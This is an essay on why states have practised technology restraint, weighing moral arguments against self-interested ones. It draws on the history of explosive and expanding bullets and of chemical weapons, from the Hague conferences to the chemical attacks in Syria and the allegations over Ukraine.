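# Moral arguments and self-interested arguments for technology restraint: what has moved states

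## Two kinds of argument, and how to tell which one worked

Technology restraint is a state's decision to forgo, limit or delay developing, holding, using or selling a technology within its reach. States have practised it mostly with weapons, and since the nineteenth century they have written much of it into treaties. Historians and political scientists disagree about why. Some credit moral objections to what the technology does to people. Others think governments gave up only what they could do without, or what they feared in the hands of an enemy. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who asks a government to restrain a technology, including artificial intelligence, has to choose which argument to make.

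The first formal agreement to ban a weapon in war shows how hard it is to separate the moral explanation from the self-interested one. In 1863 the Russian military developed a bullet that exploded on hitting hard surfaces, for use against ammunition wagons. An 1867 version also exploded on hitting soft surfaces, including human bodies. Russia then proposed a ban, and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 outlawed explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. On the declaration's 150th anniversary, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that Russia had found its own invention morally unacceptable. The reference site Crimes of War gives a more strategic explanation: Russia faced several potentially hostile land powers, and the tsar's government was reluctant to give up any new weapon unless they did too. A historical note in lagen.nu's *St Petersburg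 Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868* describes Russia as unwilling to use the bullet and equally unwilling to let another country profit from it. The first may reflect conscience and the second prudence, but the declaration doesn't show how much each mattered.

### The arguments and their forms

A self-interested argument for restraint is that restraint makes the state safer, richer or stronger. A moral argument is that the technology is wrong because of what it does to people, whatever the state gains from it. One way to sort a doubtful case is to suppose that the state could use the technology with no bad consequences for itself. Only a moral argument would keep its force. This test doesn't reveal the speaker's motives, because a general can make a moral argument in bad faith and a pacifist can argue from the budget.

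Self-interested arguments often depend on military utility, meaning how much people believe a weapon helps to win or deter wars. That belief may be wrong, and it changes. If a weapon is unreliable, or existing weapons do the same job better, a state loses little by giving it up. Even a useful weapon may not be worth having if the enemy can answer in kind, which is the argument from retaliation. The argument from spread is that a strong state that develops a cheap and powerful weapon shows weaker rivals how to build it, and so may lose its lead. Money and skilled people used for one programme are also unavailable to others. Legal liability matters more for civilian technologies, where a laboratory or company may have to pay for the damage it causes. A warning that some technology could kill everyone is also self-interested so far as it appeals to the state's own survival, but it is a moral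 argument as well when the speaker is concerned for other people's lives.

The oldest moral argument in the law of war is against unnecessary suffering, and the rule based on it prohibits weapons that injure soldiers more than military purposes require. The case against the exploding bullet was that an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of the fight, so the explosion adds pain but no advantage. Other moral arguments concern weapons that kill civilians, either because they can't be aimed precisely or because they go on killing after the war is over. Arguments from human dignity object to the way a technology treats a person, and would apply even if it caused no more deaths than the alternatives.

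Moral and self-interested arguments overlap. Whether suffering is unnecessary depends on what the weapon achieves, so applying the rule against unnecessary suffering requires a judgement of military utility, and the rule is easiest to apply to weapons that armies do not much want. The historian Elena Kempf, in *Humanitarian Calculus*, finds two ways of justifying weapons bans between the 1860s and the 1970s. One compared the wounds a weapon caused with what military surgeons could repair. The other appealed to the danger that weapons would damage global systems such as shipping lines, or destroy major cities. Damage to a shipping line harms people and is also a loss to every trading state, so the second kind of argument can move a government that has no moral interest in the matter.

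Reputational pressure is the hardest case to classify. A state faces it when others judge it by a moral standard, whether or not it shares that standard. Britain came under this pressure over the expanding or "dum-dum" bullet, which it began making near Calcutta in the 1890s. The bullet widened inside the body without exploding, and British ministers argued that the 1868 declaration did not cover it. Critics replied that it violated the declaration's spirit, and by 1907 concern for the country's reputation had led Britain to accept a ban that some of its soldiers still opposed. Without the moral argument, Britain's reputation would not have been at risk. But a government that yields for this reason is protecting its standing and may not have changed its mind about the weapon. It is fair to count such a case as a success for moral argument in creating the pressure, but not as evidence that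 it persuaded the government.

Reputation also explains less than it seems to. The political scientist Richard Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, reviewed seven books on activist campaigns and found that many of them explained success by leaders' concern for reputation. Price asked how leaders come to care in the first place. Some plainly do not, and an explanation that assumes they do leaves out what campaigners most need to know.

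### What three schools expect

Realists hold that states have no authority above them and must put their own security first. On this view, a state gives up only what is useless to it, and the more effective a weapon is, the less likely any rule is to restrain it. Realists can also explain treaties that limit useful weapons, as long as the limits constrain other states more. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) calls this use of negotiation "advantage". One of its examples is the naval agreements between the two world wars, in which the United States and Britain imposed a ratio of ten to six on Japan.

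Rationalist theories of cooperation also begin from self-interest but allow states to trade restraint for restraint. The term for such a bargain is reciprocity: restraint that lasts only as long as the other side also holds back. A standard model from game theory shows when it can last. Two states choose each year whether to hold back. Each gets R if both do, P if neither does, and T if it cheats while the other holds back, with T greater than R and R greater than P. Each threatens to abandon restraint for good if the other cheats. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year's results compared with this year's. Holding back is then worth R/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ), so restraint pays as long as

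δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Suppose a state gets 5 from cheating while the other complies (T), 3 when both comply (R) and 1 when both cheat (P). Restraint then serves its interests only if it gives next year at least half the weight of this one. If an invention makes the weapon more decisive and raises T to 9, the threshold rises to three quarters, and a bargain that suited both sides may collapse even though nobody's moral views have changed. This reasoning also depends on each state being able to see what the other is doing. If cheating is hard to detect, the threat to retaliate loses much of its effect.

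Constructivists argue instead that what a state wants is not fixed in advance, and that argument can change it. Their central idea is the norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave. A taboo is a norm so strong that governments hardly consider breaking it. On this view, officials may refuse a useful weapon, even against an enemy who cannot retaliate, because they see using it as something their country does not do. Campaigners try to bring about such refusals partly by grafting, which means winning support for a new ban by linking the weapon to one already condemned. Price coined the term in a study of the campaign against antipersonnel mines, but critics of the dum-dum bullet had used the method a century earlier, when they appealed to the ban on exploding bullets.

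Price's review is sympathetic to this school but also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of persuasion. Most of the campaigns in the seven books mixed persuasion with pressure, and Transparency International's anti-corruption campaigners appealed to both principle and self-interest. Price grants some merit to the complaint that researchers in the field neglect failed campaigns. Researchers who study mainly successful campaigns cannot tell what those campaigns did differently.

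Realists, rationalists and constructivists all expect a state to give up a weapon it thinks worthless, so a ban on such a weapon is poor evidence for any of the three schools. Their predictions differ when the weapon is useful, and differ most when the opponent has no way to respond. Realists and rationalists then expect the state to use it, while constructivists think it may not.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

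Governments' public statements can't settle which kind of argument moved them, because states may use moral language for self-interested reasons. Critics of realism have argued that if states cared only for power, their leaders would not bother with moral arguments, because nobody would believe them. In *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations*, Goldsmith and Posner (2002) answer that moral language can be common even among states with no wish to be moral, for two reasons. First, a government that refused to use it would look unstable or hostile, so even cynical governments have reason to use it, and once they all do, it no longer distinguishes the sincere ones from the rest. Second, when several states would gain by acting together, the language of obligation helps them settle who does what. An earlier working paper of the same title (Posner and Goldsmith 2000) had already concluded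 that such rhetoric comes from strategic incentives and not from a desire to comply with morality or law.

A model in which selfish states talk morally shows that moral talk is compatible with selfishness, but not that the states which talk this way are in fact selfish. Public statements cannot settle whether a state acted from moral or selfish motives. Conversely, a minister with a moral objection may present it to the army and the treasury as a way to save money, because that is the argument they will listen to.

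A signed treaty also doesn't show why its supporters wanted it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims: gaining an advantage, dismantling weapons and the interests behind them (disarmament), and removing the incentive to strike first (stability). The Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, served all three. People with incompatible theories of what causes war could support the same text, so "the state's motive" may be a combination of different supporters' motives.

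### How states make a ban binding

The legal steps that follow a government's statements commit it to more than the statements do, though some steps demand more than others. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes its wording. Under the general rules in the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, adoption requires the consent of the participating states or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Some bodies work by consensus, which means a text passes only if no state objects. Any holder state, meaning one that has the technology, is building it or plans to rely on it, can then veto the text.

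Signature usually comes next. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs a typical multilateral treaty does not yet take on its duties, but must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies. The interval gives its government time to seek approval at home and pass any laws it needs. There is generally no deadline, so a state can win praise for signing and never ratify. A state that did not sign can often join later in a single step, called accession. The treaty normally sets the conditions for its entry into force, commonly a fixed number of ratifications.

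A state may also join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state. Reservations must be compatible with the treaty's purpose, and some treaties forbid them. Historians can use reservations as evidence of which rules a government thought it might break. States withdraw by following the procedure set out in the treaty.

Under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), states ban particular weapons through protocols adopted by consensus. Each state chooses which protocols to accept, but must accept at least two when it joins. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, 127 states had joined the convention by July 2024, but only 110 had accepted its protocol on blinding lasers and 98 its protocol on explosive remnants of war.

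### Four tests

Better evidence of motive comes from what governments did, when they did it, and what officials wrote in private. This evidence supports four tests, each of which should give a different result depending on what moved the state.

| Test | Self-interested argument | Moral argument | Reputational pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of a change of position | It follows a new estimate of military utility, cost or a rival's strength | It follows new evidence of harm or a moral appeal, while military utility stays the same | It follows bad publicity, or comes just before a conference or vote |
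| Differences between states that heard the same argument | States divide by what they stand to gain or lose | States with similar stakes divide by their values, and some holder states accept the ban | States that depend most on the good opinion of allies or voters give way first |
| Private records against public statements | Officials discuss utility, cost and retaliation, and keep moral language for the public | Officials press the moral objection on each other, even against military advice | Officials discuss embarrassment, allies and the press |
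| Behaviour once restraint becomes costly | Restraint ends, or lasts only while the enemy also holds back | Restraint lasts, even against an enemy who cannot retaliate | Restraint lasts while others are watching, and breaches are secret or come with excuses |

Governments' positions on banning bombing from the air changed between 1899 and 1907 according to the advantage they expected, although the humanitarian case stayed much the same. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates agreed to prohibit dropping projectiles from balloons for five years. Balloons were then inaccurate and of little use for attack. France, Germany and Italy opposed renewing the ban in 1907, which an observer writing three years later attributed to the progress each had made in aeronautics. Britain had refused to ratify the 1899 ban, but by 1907 it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy, and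 it supported an extension.

Few cases are this clear. A moral campaign and an unfavourable military review may fall in the same year, and a government that has already decided to scrap a weapon has good reason to delay the announcement until a conference where it will get credit. The date of the internal decision is therefore more useful than the date of the announcement, which may come much later. Comparing states is also difficult, because countries with different stakes usually differ in many other ways. The most informative comparisons are between states with similar armies and similar enemies that chose differently.

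Private records can overturn a public explanation. At the Hague in 1899, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, defended expanding bullets as necessary in colonial wars, where in Ardagh's telling opponents kept advancing after several wounds. He conceded that armies had no need of them in wars between "civilised" states. British diplomatic correspondence suggests that Britain wanted to keep the bullets available for a war in Europe, where its small army would depend on superior technology. Such archives open late, if at all, but interviews can fill part of the gap. The legal scholar Michael Scharf notes that critics found Goldsmith and Posner's later readings of motive largely conjectural, and asked for evidence of the legal arguments officials had actually made and how policymakers had responded. To provide it, Scharf interviewed the ten living former Legal Advisers of the US State Department.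 Retired officials may flatter themselves, but memoranda can mislead too, because a civil servant trying to persuade a defence ministry will probably make a case based on defence, whatever their own reasons.

The hardest test is whether states follow a norm when doing so is against their interests. By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities, whatever they had said beforehand. But when French aircraft first attacked German factories on a large scale in 1915, France justified the raid by saying that the factories made poison gas. The norm did not prevent the bombing, but the French government still felt it owed an explanation, which is roughly what one would expect from reputational pressure.

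Restraint that survives a war doesn't prove conscience, because fear of retaliation produces the same behaviour. We can separate the two motives by looking at how a state treats opponents who cannot retaliate in kind, and by this test the declaration of 1868 is poor evidence of conscience. The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* states that "the necessities of war ought to yield to the requirements of humanity." Yet Britain accepted the text only after a clause was added that limited the duty to wars among the parties, which left the bullets lawful against African and Asian peoples outside the agreement. The Geneva Convention of 1864, on the care of wounded soldiers, had contained no explicit condition of this kind. In a war with another industrial power, a government could fairly refuse to bind its own soldiers while the enemy's remained free, but that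 reason doesn't apply when the enemy has no exploding bullets.

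## Chemical weapons: moral revulsion, fear of retaliation and low military value

Chemical weapons injure or kill by poisoning rather than by blast or fragments. States agreed to restrain them in 1899, 1925 and 1993, and each agreement has been violated. Yet armies with large stocks of gas and officers who wanted to use it have mostly not used it. Gas is therefore better evidence of why states hold back than a weapon armies could easily do without.

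### A ban on a weapon that barely existed

The delegates at The Hague in 1899 renewed an old rule against poison without debating it. Even that rule may have come from self-interest. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) cites a 1968 report for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that traced the rule to medieval monarchs' fear that their rivals would poison them.

Gas shells were a newer question, because no army had any in service. Most of the powers nevertheless promised not to use projectiles whose object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Mattox (2020), in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, points out that the promise applied only in wars among the parties and lapsed as soon as a state outside the agreement joined the fighting.

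The American delegate, the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused even this. The conference minutes, quoted by the political scientist Duerr, record that he objected to giving up "means which later on might be usefully employed" by a country that might have to fight. He also attacked the moral case, arguing that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and that nobody could say whether gas was more or less merciful than other weapons until somebody had tried it. He saw no logic in worrying about men choked by gas when every navy was ready to sink a ship at night and leave hundreds of sailors to drown. Another member of the American commission noticed "a certain disposition" among the other delegations "to attach odium" to this position. The United States still stayed out, so reputational pressure already existed in 1899 but was too weak to change the American vote.

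Realists can easily explain why some states agreed to the ban, since it didn't require them to give up anything they had. In *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), Price and Tannenwald largely accept this explanation, arguing that the delegates agreed because they didn't expect the declaration to matter much. They argue that it still mattered, because later negotiators could present each new ban as a restatement of an old one. They doubt that states would have agreed to any ban in the 1920s without the declaration.

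### The First World War and the Geneva Protocol

Germany released chlorine near Ypres in April 1915, after both armies had dug in and neither could advance. General Erich von Falkenhayn argued that ordinary weapons often failed completely against trenches, and that German industry could easily make gas. Germany answered the charge that it had broken the 1899 declaration by saying that the gas had come from cylinders, not projectiles. The Allies soon used gas too. The British general Charles Ferguson called it "a cowardly form of warfare" but said that Britain must copy it, since expressions of abhorrence would not make the enemy stop. His advice followed the logic of reciprocity once restraint has broken down. There is no reason to think his moral objection was insincere, but it did not change that advice.

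Gas also had moral defenders. Mattox reports that about 93 per cent of the war's roughly 1.29 million gas casualties survived, though about 12 per cent were permanently disabled. Defenders concluded that gas was the most humane weapon of the war. Soldiers who had been through a gas attack disagreed. Ernest Shepard, a British sergeant major, wrote that men who died of gas had "died like rats in a trap", and that losing as many in actual fighting would have troubled the regiment less. He objected to the manner of death, which survival rates did not address. According to Price's 1995 article, people who called gas cruel rarely compared it with high explosive, while people who opposed a ban regularly did.

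Officials disagreed about gas after the war. In 1919 Winston Churchill, then Britain's war minister, called objections to tear gas "sheer affectation" and recommended using gas against "uncivilised tribes". The German chemist Fritz Haber, who had directed the first chlorine attack, predicted that no army could ignore gas in a future war.

A publicity campaign by people who wanted more gas helped revive the idea of a ban. In the United States and Britain, the chemical industry was seeking protective tariffs, and the military gas departments were trying to avoid closure. Price and Tannenwald describe how both groups spread exaggerated accounts of what gas would do to cities in the next war. Opponents of gas repeated the same stories, and this argument from danger persuaded the public that governments should prohibit the weapon, the opposite of what the industry and the gas departments wanted.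 The fear was out of proportion to the danger at the time, since troops can protect themselves against gas better than against most new weapons.

The United States, which had refused the ban in 1899, now led the effort. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like other weapons, with a limit only on attacking cities. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes overrode them and obtained a complete ban on first use. He would have settled for less if anyone had resisted, but the other delegates thought the clause was neither new nor very important, because it left them free to prepare for chemical war. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its gas clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

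The protocol did not prohibit making or storing gas. Most states also joined with reservations that it would cease to bind them towards any power that violated it. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* explains that these reservations, not the protocol's own text, turned it into a promise not to strike first. States kept their gas and used the reservations to warn each other that they could retaliate with it. A government with no moral objection to gas could sign on those terms.

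The US Senate would not accept even that. Senator David Reed argued that the protocol would oblige American soldiers to stab and shell "the next savage race" they fought instead of blinding them for an hour, and he mocked the idea that this was humane. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

### Why armies did not use gas in Europe after 1939

By 1939 the main European powers had gas and expected their enemies to use it. Germany soon had nerve agents too, which were far deadlier than chlorine or mustard gas and which the Allies lacked. Yet no army used gas on any significant scale on the battlefields of Europe in nearly six years of war. Conscience can't explain Germany's restraint, because the same government murdered Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers.

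The usual explanation for restraint in Europe during the Second World War is deterrence. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan used it in China, in both cases against an enemy that could not reply in kind. In Europe every side could, and Britain and the United States, whose bombers could reach German cities, warned publicly that they would. Fear of retaliation worked even where the facts did not justify it. When Hitler asked about nerve agents in 1943, the industrial chemist Otto Ambros told him that the Allies could probably make them too. The American general Omar Bradley wrote after the war that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach might have thrown back the Normandy landing. Germany was desperate then and had a suitable weapon, but did not use it, which is easier to understand if its leaders feared gas attacks by Allied aircraft.

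British records from the same summer largely support this explanation. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Churchill asked the chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded calculation of what gas could do to Germany, and told them it was absurd to consider morality. They advised that gas would not be decisive and would invite retaliation. Churchill gave way, complaining of having to face "the parsons and the warriors" at the same time. The parsons had not persuaded him, but he still counted them as an obstacle, which is roughly how governments experience reputational pressure.

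Deterrence explains less outside Europe. Price and Tannenwald list wars in which one side had gas but did not use it, even though the other could not retaliate in kind: the Spanish Civil War, Korea, France's wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. However, the United States did use tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, which it said were not chemical warfare. Observers also accused the Soviet Union of gas attacks in Afghanistan, though Price noted in a 1995 article that nobody had substantiated the charge. Even with these caveats, the list is too long for fear of retaliation in kind to be the only explanation.

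Price and Tannenwald also object that fear of retaliation alone does not explain why Britain and Germany refrained from using gas in Europe. Both countries also had reason to fear incendiary bombing and submarine attacks on merchant ships, yet they went ahead with both. Price and Tannenwald argue that decades of condemnation had made the use of gas a threshold, so crossing it would have been a grave political decision, whereas a heavier bombing raid only extended an existing practice. Without that history, they argue, armies would probably have adopted gas as ordinary equipment, and its use would have caused no particular controversy.

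Some of the evidence for the taboo comes from unsentimental military officers. In June 1940, with a German invasion expected, the head of the British army proposed spraying the landing beaches with mustard gas. Major General Henderson, a senior officer in home defence, objected that some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill favoured the plan, and Britain prepared to carry it out despite this objection.

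The political scientist Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), offered a third explanation, based on how armed forces prefer to fight. Treaties and public opinion had condemned gas, unrestricted submarine warfare and the bombing of civilians, but only the restraint on gas survived. Legro argued that this was because the German navy had built its plans around submarines and Britain's air force around bombers, while neither country's army had made gas part of its plans. The German army wanted to move rapidly, and contaminated ground slows the attacker too. Army officers therefore did not press to use gas, and their troops were poorly prepared when the question of using it arose.

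Legro's comparison weakens any simple claim that moral condemnation restrains states, because condemnation of submarines and bombers failed to restrain the same governments in the same war. But the armies' dislike of gas itself needs explaining. It came partly from experience, since gas had not broken the deadlock in 1915–18, and partly from law. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* cites a German study, written for the US Chemical Corps after the war, which held that legal restraints were at least partly responsible for the low priority of gas in Germany's allocation of resources. Price and Tannenwald argue more generally that historians who play down morality in the wartime decisions still rely on legal and moral opposition to explain why the armies were unready.

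The three explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they apply at different times. Moral condemnation between the wars helped to keep gas out of ordinary military planning. Once the Second World War had begun, fear of retaliation and doubts about military utility explain most of the decisions in the surviving records. The fact that gas had not been used later became a moral argument against it. At a 1990 Senate hearing on Iraq, speakers said gas was so reprehensible that even Hitler had not used it, though nobody present knew why he hadn't.

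### General Marshall's proposal

The war against Japan is a clearer test of the taboo, because Japan had little means of retaliating against American forces. American soldiers were dying in assaults on caves and tunnels where gas would have worked well. Brigadier General Alden Waitt of the Chemical Warfare Service argued this during the war, according to an article on the website of the American Legion (2013), a veterans' organisation. But President Roosevelt firmly opposed gas and had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use it first.

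On 29 May 1945, in the ninth week of the battle for Okinawa, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested to Secretary of War Henry Stimson that American forces use gas against the last pockets of resistance on outlying islands. He said it did not have to be the newest or most powerful kind, only enough to make the defenders too sick to fight while American troops kept their distance. Marshall thought gas was no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers, said it did not have to be used near civilians, and believed public opinion could be dealt with.

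Officials who could discuss using gas in this way were not bound by a taboo in the strict sense. Marshall was not enthusiastic about gas. But he faced two moral claims, one against using a condemned weapon and the other against sending men to die when an alternative existed, and the second had come to seem stronger. A norm can bind people firmly until it conflicts with something else they value, and then give way quickly. Yet the norm still influenced the proposal, which restricted gas to remote islands and weaker agents and included plans to calm the public, precautions that nobody would take with artillery.

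The date also matters because Germany had surrendered three weeks earlier. Before the surrender, using gas in the Pacific might have given Germany an excuse to use it in Europe, where British cities were within range. Price and Tannenwald's description of the Pacific as a plain case of restraint without deterrence therefore fits only the last three months of the war. Other restraints were weakening in the same period, as Price acknowledges in his 1995 article. Roosevelt was dead, and racist propaganda had made gas against the Japanese more acceptable to much of the American public.

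The government did not take up Marshall's idea. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, regarded Roosevelt's promise as still in force. Japan surrendered in August after the United States had used atomic bombs, against which there was not yet a comparable taboo, so the government never faced the harder decision of whether to use gas in an invasion of Japan. The episode shows that the norm could delay the use of gas and shift the burden of proof onto those who wanted it. It is much less certain that the norm would have survived an invasion costing tens of thousands of American lives.

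### Giving up the stockpiles

The Geneva Protocol let governments keep gas in case an enemy used it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, removed that option. It bans the development, production, storage, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Members cannot attach reservations to its articles, so they cannot keep a right to retaliate with chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and civilian chemical plants, which gives members the checks on one another that reciprocity requires.

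Iraq's attacks did the most to make full disarmament achievable. Iraq used gas against Iran from 1983 and against its own Kurdish population, most notoriously at Halabja in March 1988, where it killed several thousand people. Other governments were slow to respond. Price calls their reaction tepid and consistent with a long habit of tolerating gas outside the industrialised world. Until the last year of the war, Iraq denied using gas; it then pleaded self-defence. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told reporters in July 1988, "You are living on a civilized continent." Price and Tannenwald observe that, unlike Germany in 1915 and Senator Reed in the 1920s, Iraq never claimed that gas was humane.

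Negotiations on the convention sped up only after the fighting had stopped, and by then there was a self-interested argument for a ban as well as the moral shock. American officials believed that as many as twenty countries had chemical weapons or were trying to get them. Gas added little to the power of a state with a modern air force, but it could give a weaker enemy a cheap way to threaten cities and tie down troops. The strongest states would therefore lose the least from a universal ban. Several Arab governments recognized this and objected that the major powers wanted to abolish "the poor man's atomic bomb" while Israel kept its undeclared nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald add that these governments did not defend using gas. The governments asked why the ban did not extend to nuclear weapons, and by grouping the two kinds of weapon together they made gas look less acceptable than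 before.

Military opinion had meanwhile turned against gas. Mattox suggests that moral scruples may not be the main reason gas is rarely used, and that great powers found it more trouble than it was worth. Gas doesn't suit most of the wars they plan for, wind can blow it back, protective equipment reduces its effect, and storing and moving it is dangerous. The Gulf War of 1991 publicly supported these views. An American intelligence officer had expected it to be a chemical war "probably from the very first hour", but Iraq never used its gas, and the United States and its allies won without using any. That May, President George H. W. Bush announced that once the convention took effect, the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation for a chemical attack. He also dropped an earlier demand to keep a small reserve until every state capable of making chemical weapons had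 joined.

The timing suggests that this decision was about military utility. The moral horror of gas was the same in 1991 as in 1985, when the United States was preparing to make new chemical weapons. Price and his colleagues would reply that low utility was partly the result of the norm. An army that has avoided a weapon for decades will have bought other equipment and trained for other methods, so it will truthfully report that it doesn't need the weapon. Both claims can be correct. Low utility explains why Washington moved when it did, and the older stigma helps explain why gas had no strong constituency left to defend it.

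Chemical manufacturers had their own reasons to support the convention. Iraq had bought ingredients and equipment from Western firms, and in 1985 exporting countries began coordinating controls on such sales through the Australia Group. Companies did not want the public to associate them with Halabja, and they preferred one predictable set of rules to suspicion of every shipment. American firms helped negotiators design inspections that would protect trade secrets. They also stood to lose business if their government did not join, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members.

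### The Senate vote of 1997

The struggle over American ratification shows which of these arguments persuaded undecided people. The convention was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition with support from several former defence secretaries. Hardly anyone defended gas. Opponents said that inspectors could not detect cheating, that Iraq, Libya and North Korea would stay outside, that inspections would burden American business, and that the articles on chemical trade and assistance would help hostile states acquire the technology.

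The Clinton administration and its Republican allies answered mostly in the same terms. They argued that Congress had voted in 1985 to destroy most of the American stockpile, so the country would be disarming anyway, and the convention would oblige others to do the same. Senior military officers endorsed the convention. The Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost American companies about $600 million a year in exports. A state that had not ratified would also have no seat on the OPCW's governing council and none of its nationals among the organization's inspectors. Supporters also argued that staying out would hurt the United States' reputation, because it would join Libya and Iraq outside a treaty it had largely designed.

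A security guarantee removed the last obstacle to ratification. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, announced his support after President Clinton promised in writing to withdraw if other members used the convention to spread chemical weapons technology or to weaken export controls. On 24 April the Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour.

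The concessions that changed votes in the Senate are better evidence of what moved senators than their public speeches, and those concessions concerned inspection, trade and the right to withdraw. Both sides accepted the moral condemnation of gas, so no senator could comfortably propose that the United States keep chemical weapons and be ready to use them. Senators decided the remaining question, whether this treaty was a good way to get rid of other countries' chemical weapons, on self-interested grounds.

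### Syria, Ukraine and what a denial proves

On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed about 1,400 people by the American count. Within weeks, Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention under pressure from Russia and the United States. It did so to avert the threat of air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Bashar al-Assad's government was protecting itself, and nothing suggests that anyone had persuaded it that gas was wrong. But it faced that threat because other governments treated gas as different from the shells and bombs that had already killed about 100,000 people.

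In an essay on the politics blog Duck of Minerva that year, Price argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo. Both sides in Syria denied using gas, which implied that no one who admitted using it could expect to be accepted as a legitimate government. Price drew on an older constructivist argument that a norm can survive a violation, and that the evidence is how the violator justifies the act and how others respond. By that standard, the international operation to remove Syria's stockpile was encouraging, since governments had largely overlooked Iraq's attacks in the 1980s.

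Critics questioned whether the norm deserved so much attention. The political scientist John Mueller doubted that gas was worse than ordinary rifles, and Betcy Jose argued that the gas deaths were a small part of a much longer list of crimes. Price agreed that death by gas is not necessarily more horrible than other deaths. But he replied that no country had been contemplating intervention before the gas attacks, so the attention to gas had not displaced any other rescue. Charli Carpenter, another critic, accepted part of this in a comment on the essay but still worried that outrage over gas might make conventional atrocities seem more permissible. Neither she nor Price had evidence on that point, and Price acknowledged that he had none for the opposite claim.

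A more direct challenge is that a government that cares nothing for the norm will still deny a gas attack if admitting it would bring sanctions or missiles, just as cynical states have reason to use moral language. Syria's later conduct supports the sceptics. It declared chemical weapons at 26 sites, but the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more (Taha 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that government forces used sarin and dropped barrel bombs of chlorine, killing or injuring thousands, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria and Russia denied it throughout. Mohamad Katoub, the envoy of the government that replaced Assad's, told state television that the old regime had used chemical weapons for 12 years, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges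 Full Cooperation With OPCW* reported. Syria was a party to the convention for most of that time.

Other states responded, but slowly. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first such suspension of any member (Newsday, 2026). It was to last until Syria completed a list of measures, which OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) recalls. The suspension did not make Assad's government disclose its hidden weapons. Syria disclosed them only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024 and their leaders set about repairing relations with the West. In September 2026 Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. The OPCW had already restored Syria's vote in July, by consensus and on a proposal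 from 67 states. In November its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the country's cooperation, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, a report for Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026). Reputational pressure worked well on a government that needed foreign approval, after failing for years with Assad's, which could survive on Russian and Iranian support.

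Price also predicted that Syria would not set off a rush of imitators, which has held up only partly. Islamic State used chemical weapons in the same war, and Russia has been accused of using them in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW in March 2026 that it had documented more than 12,500 incidents, up from the 6,900 it had reported a year earlier. Many involved tear gas grenades, often dropped from drones to drive soldiers out of their positions. Laboratories designated by the OPCW found the riot control agent CS in samples from three visits, though this does not in itself establish who used it. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *European spy agencies accuse Russia of widespread chemical weapons usage in Ukraine* (2025) reports that European intelligence agencies have accused Russia directly. The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* (2026)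 calls the allegations difficult to dispute.

Russia denies the allegations. In early 2025 it questioned how the samples had been handled and accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. Its envoy to the OPCW repeated the accusation in November 2026, saying that Ukraine's sponsors were hiding its crimes (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Спонсоры Киева пытаются скрыть преступления, заявил постпред России в ОЗХО*).

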